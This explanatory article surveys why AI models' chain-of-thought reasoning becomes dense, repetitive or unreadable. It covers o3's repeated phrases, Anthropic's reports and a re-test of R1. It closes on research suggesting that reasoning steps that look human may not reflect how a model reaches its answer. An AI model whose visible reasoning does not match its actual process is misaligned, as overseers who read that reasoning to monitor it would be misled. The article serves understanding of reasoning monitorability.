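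Anthropic reports milder changes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Anthropic's measures of illegible thinking also rose somewhat for Claude Sonnet 5, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*. This text was mostly dense or repetitive, with occasional words in the wrong language and some passages that had no spaces between words, but it was rarely impossible to understand.

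Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, but it could have this effect in several ways. Rewards for right answers don't require ordinary English, so a model's style may drift. Penalties for length may favor shorthand, like the notes people write for themselves. Either process could make the reasoning harder to read without improving it. In one transcript, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, which probably didn't improve its answer.

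The data a model is first trained on may matter as much as the rewards. If developers train a new model on an older model's reasoning, it can inherit the older model's odd vocabulary. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* suggest this as a reason some GPT-5 models write like o3. Safety training may also have caused some of o3's worst passages. A commenter who had worked on the transcripts reports that extreme repetition was far rarer before safety training, although words already had unusual meanings.

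Faulty software can produce gibberish too. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of an earlier test of DeepSeek's R1, using a different hosting company. The model answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how hard the reasoning was to read. The average score was about 2.3. The highest was 5, and the three answers with that score were still understandable. R1 also answered more questions correctly than in the earlier test, so the earlier gibberish probably came from a badly configured copy of the model.

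Many capable models write mostly readable reasoning, so strange language isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. The commenters disagree about why these models stay readable. One possibility is that they started from readable examples, and good imitation at the beginning had a lasting effect. Another is that developers reward readable reasoning, directly or indirectly, so the text may look human because training favored text that does. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because developers publish little about this training and few full transcripts.

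Readable steps may also have little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of a model's reasoning steps barely reduced its performance. The removed steps may have been redundant, but if a model can reach the same answer without them, their resemblance to human reasoning is weak evidence that the model reached its answer as a human would.
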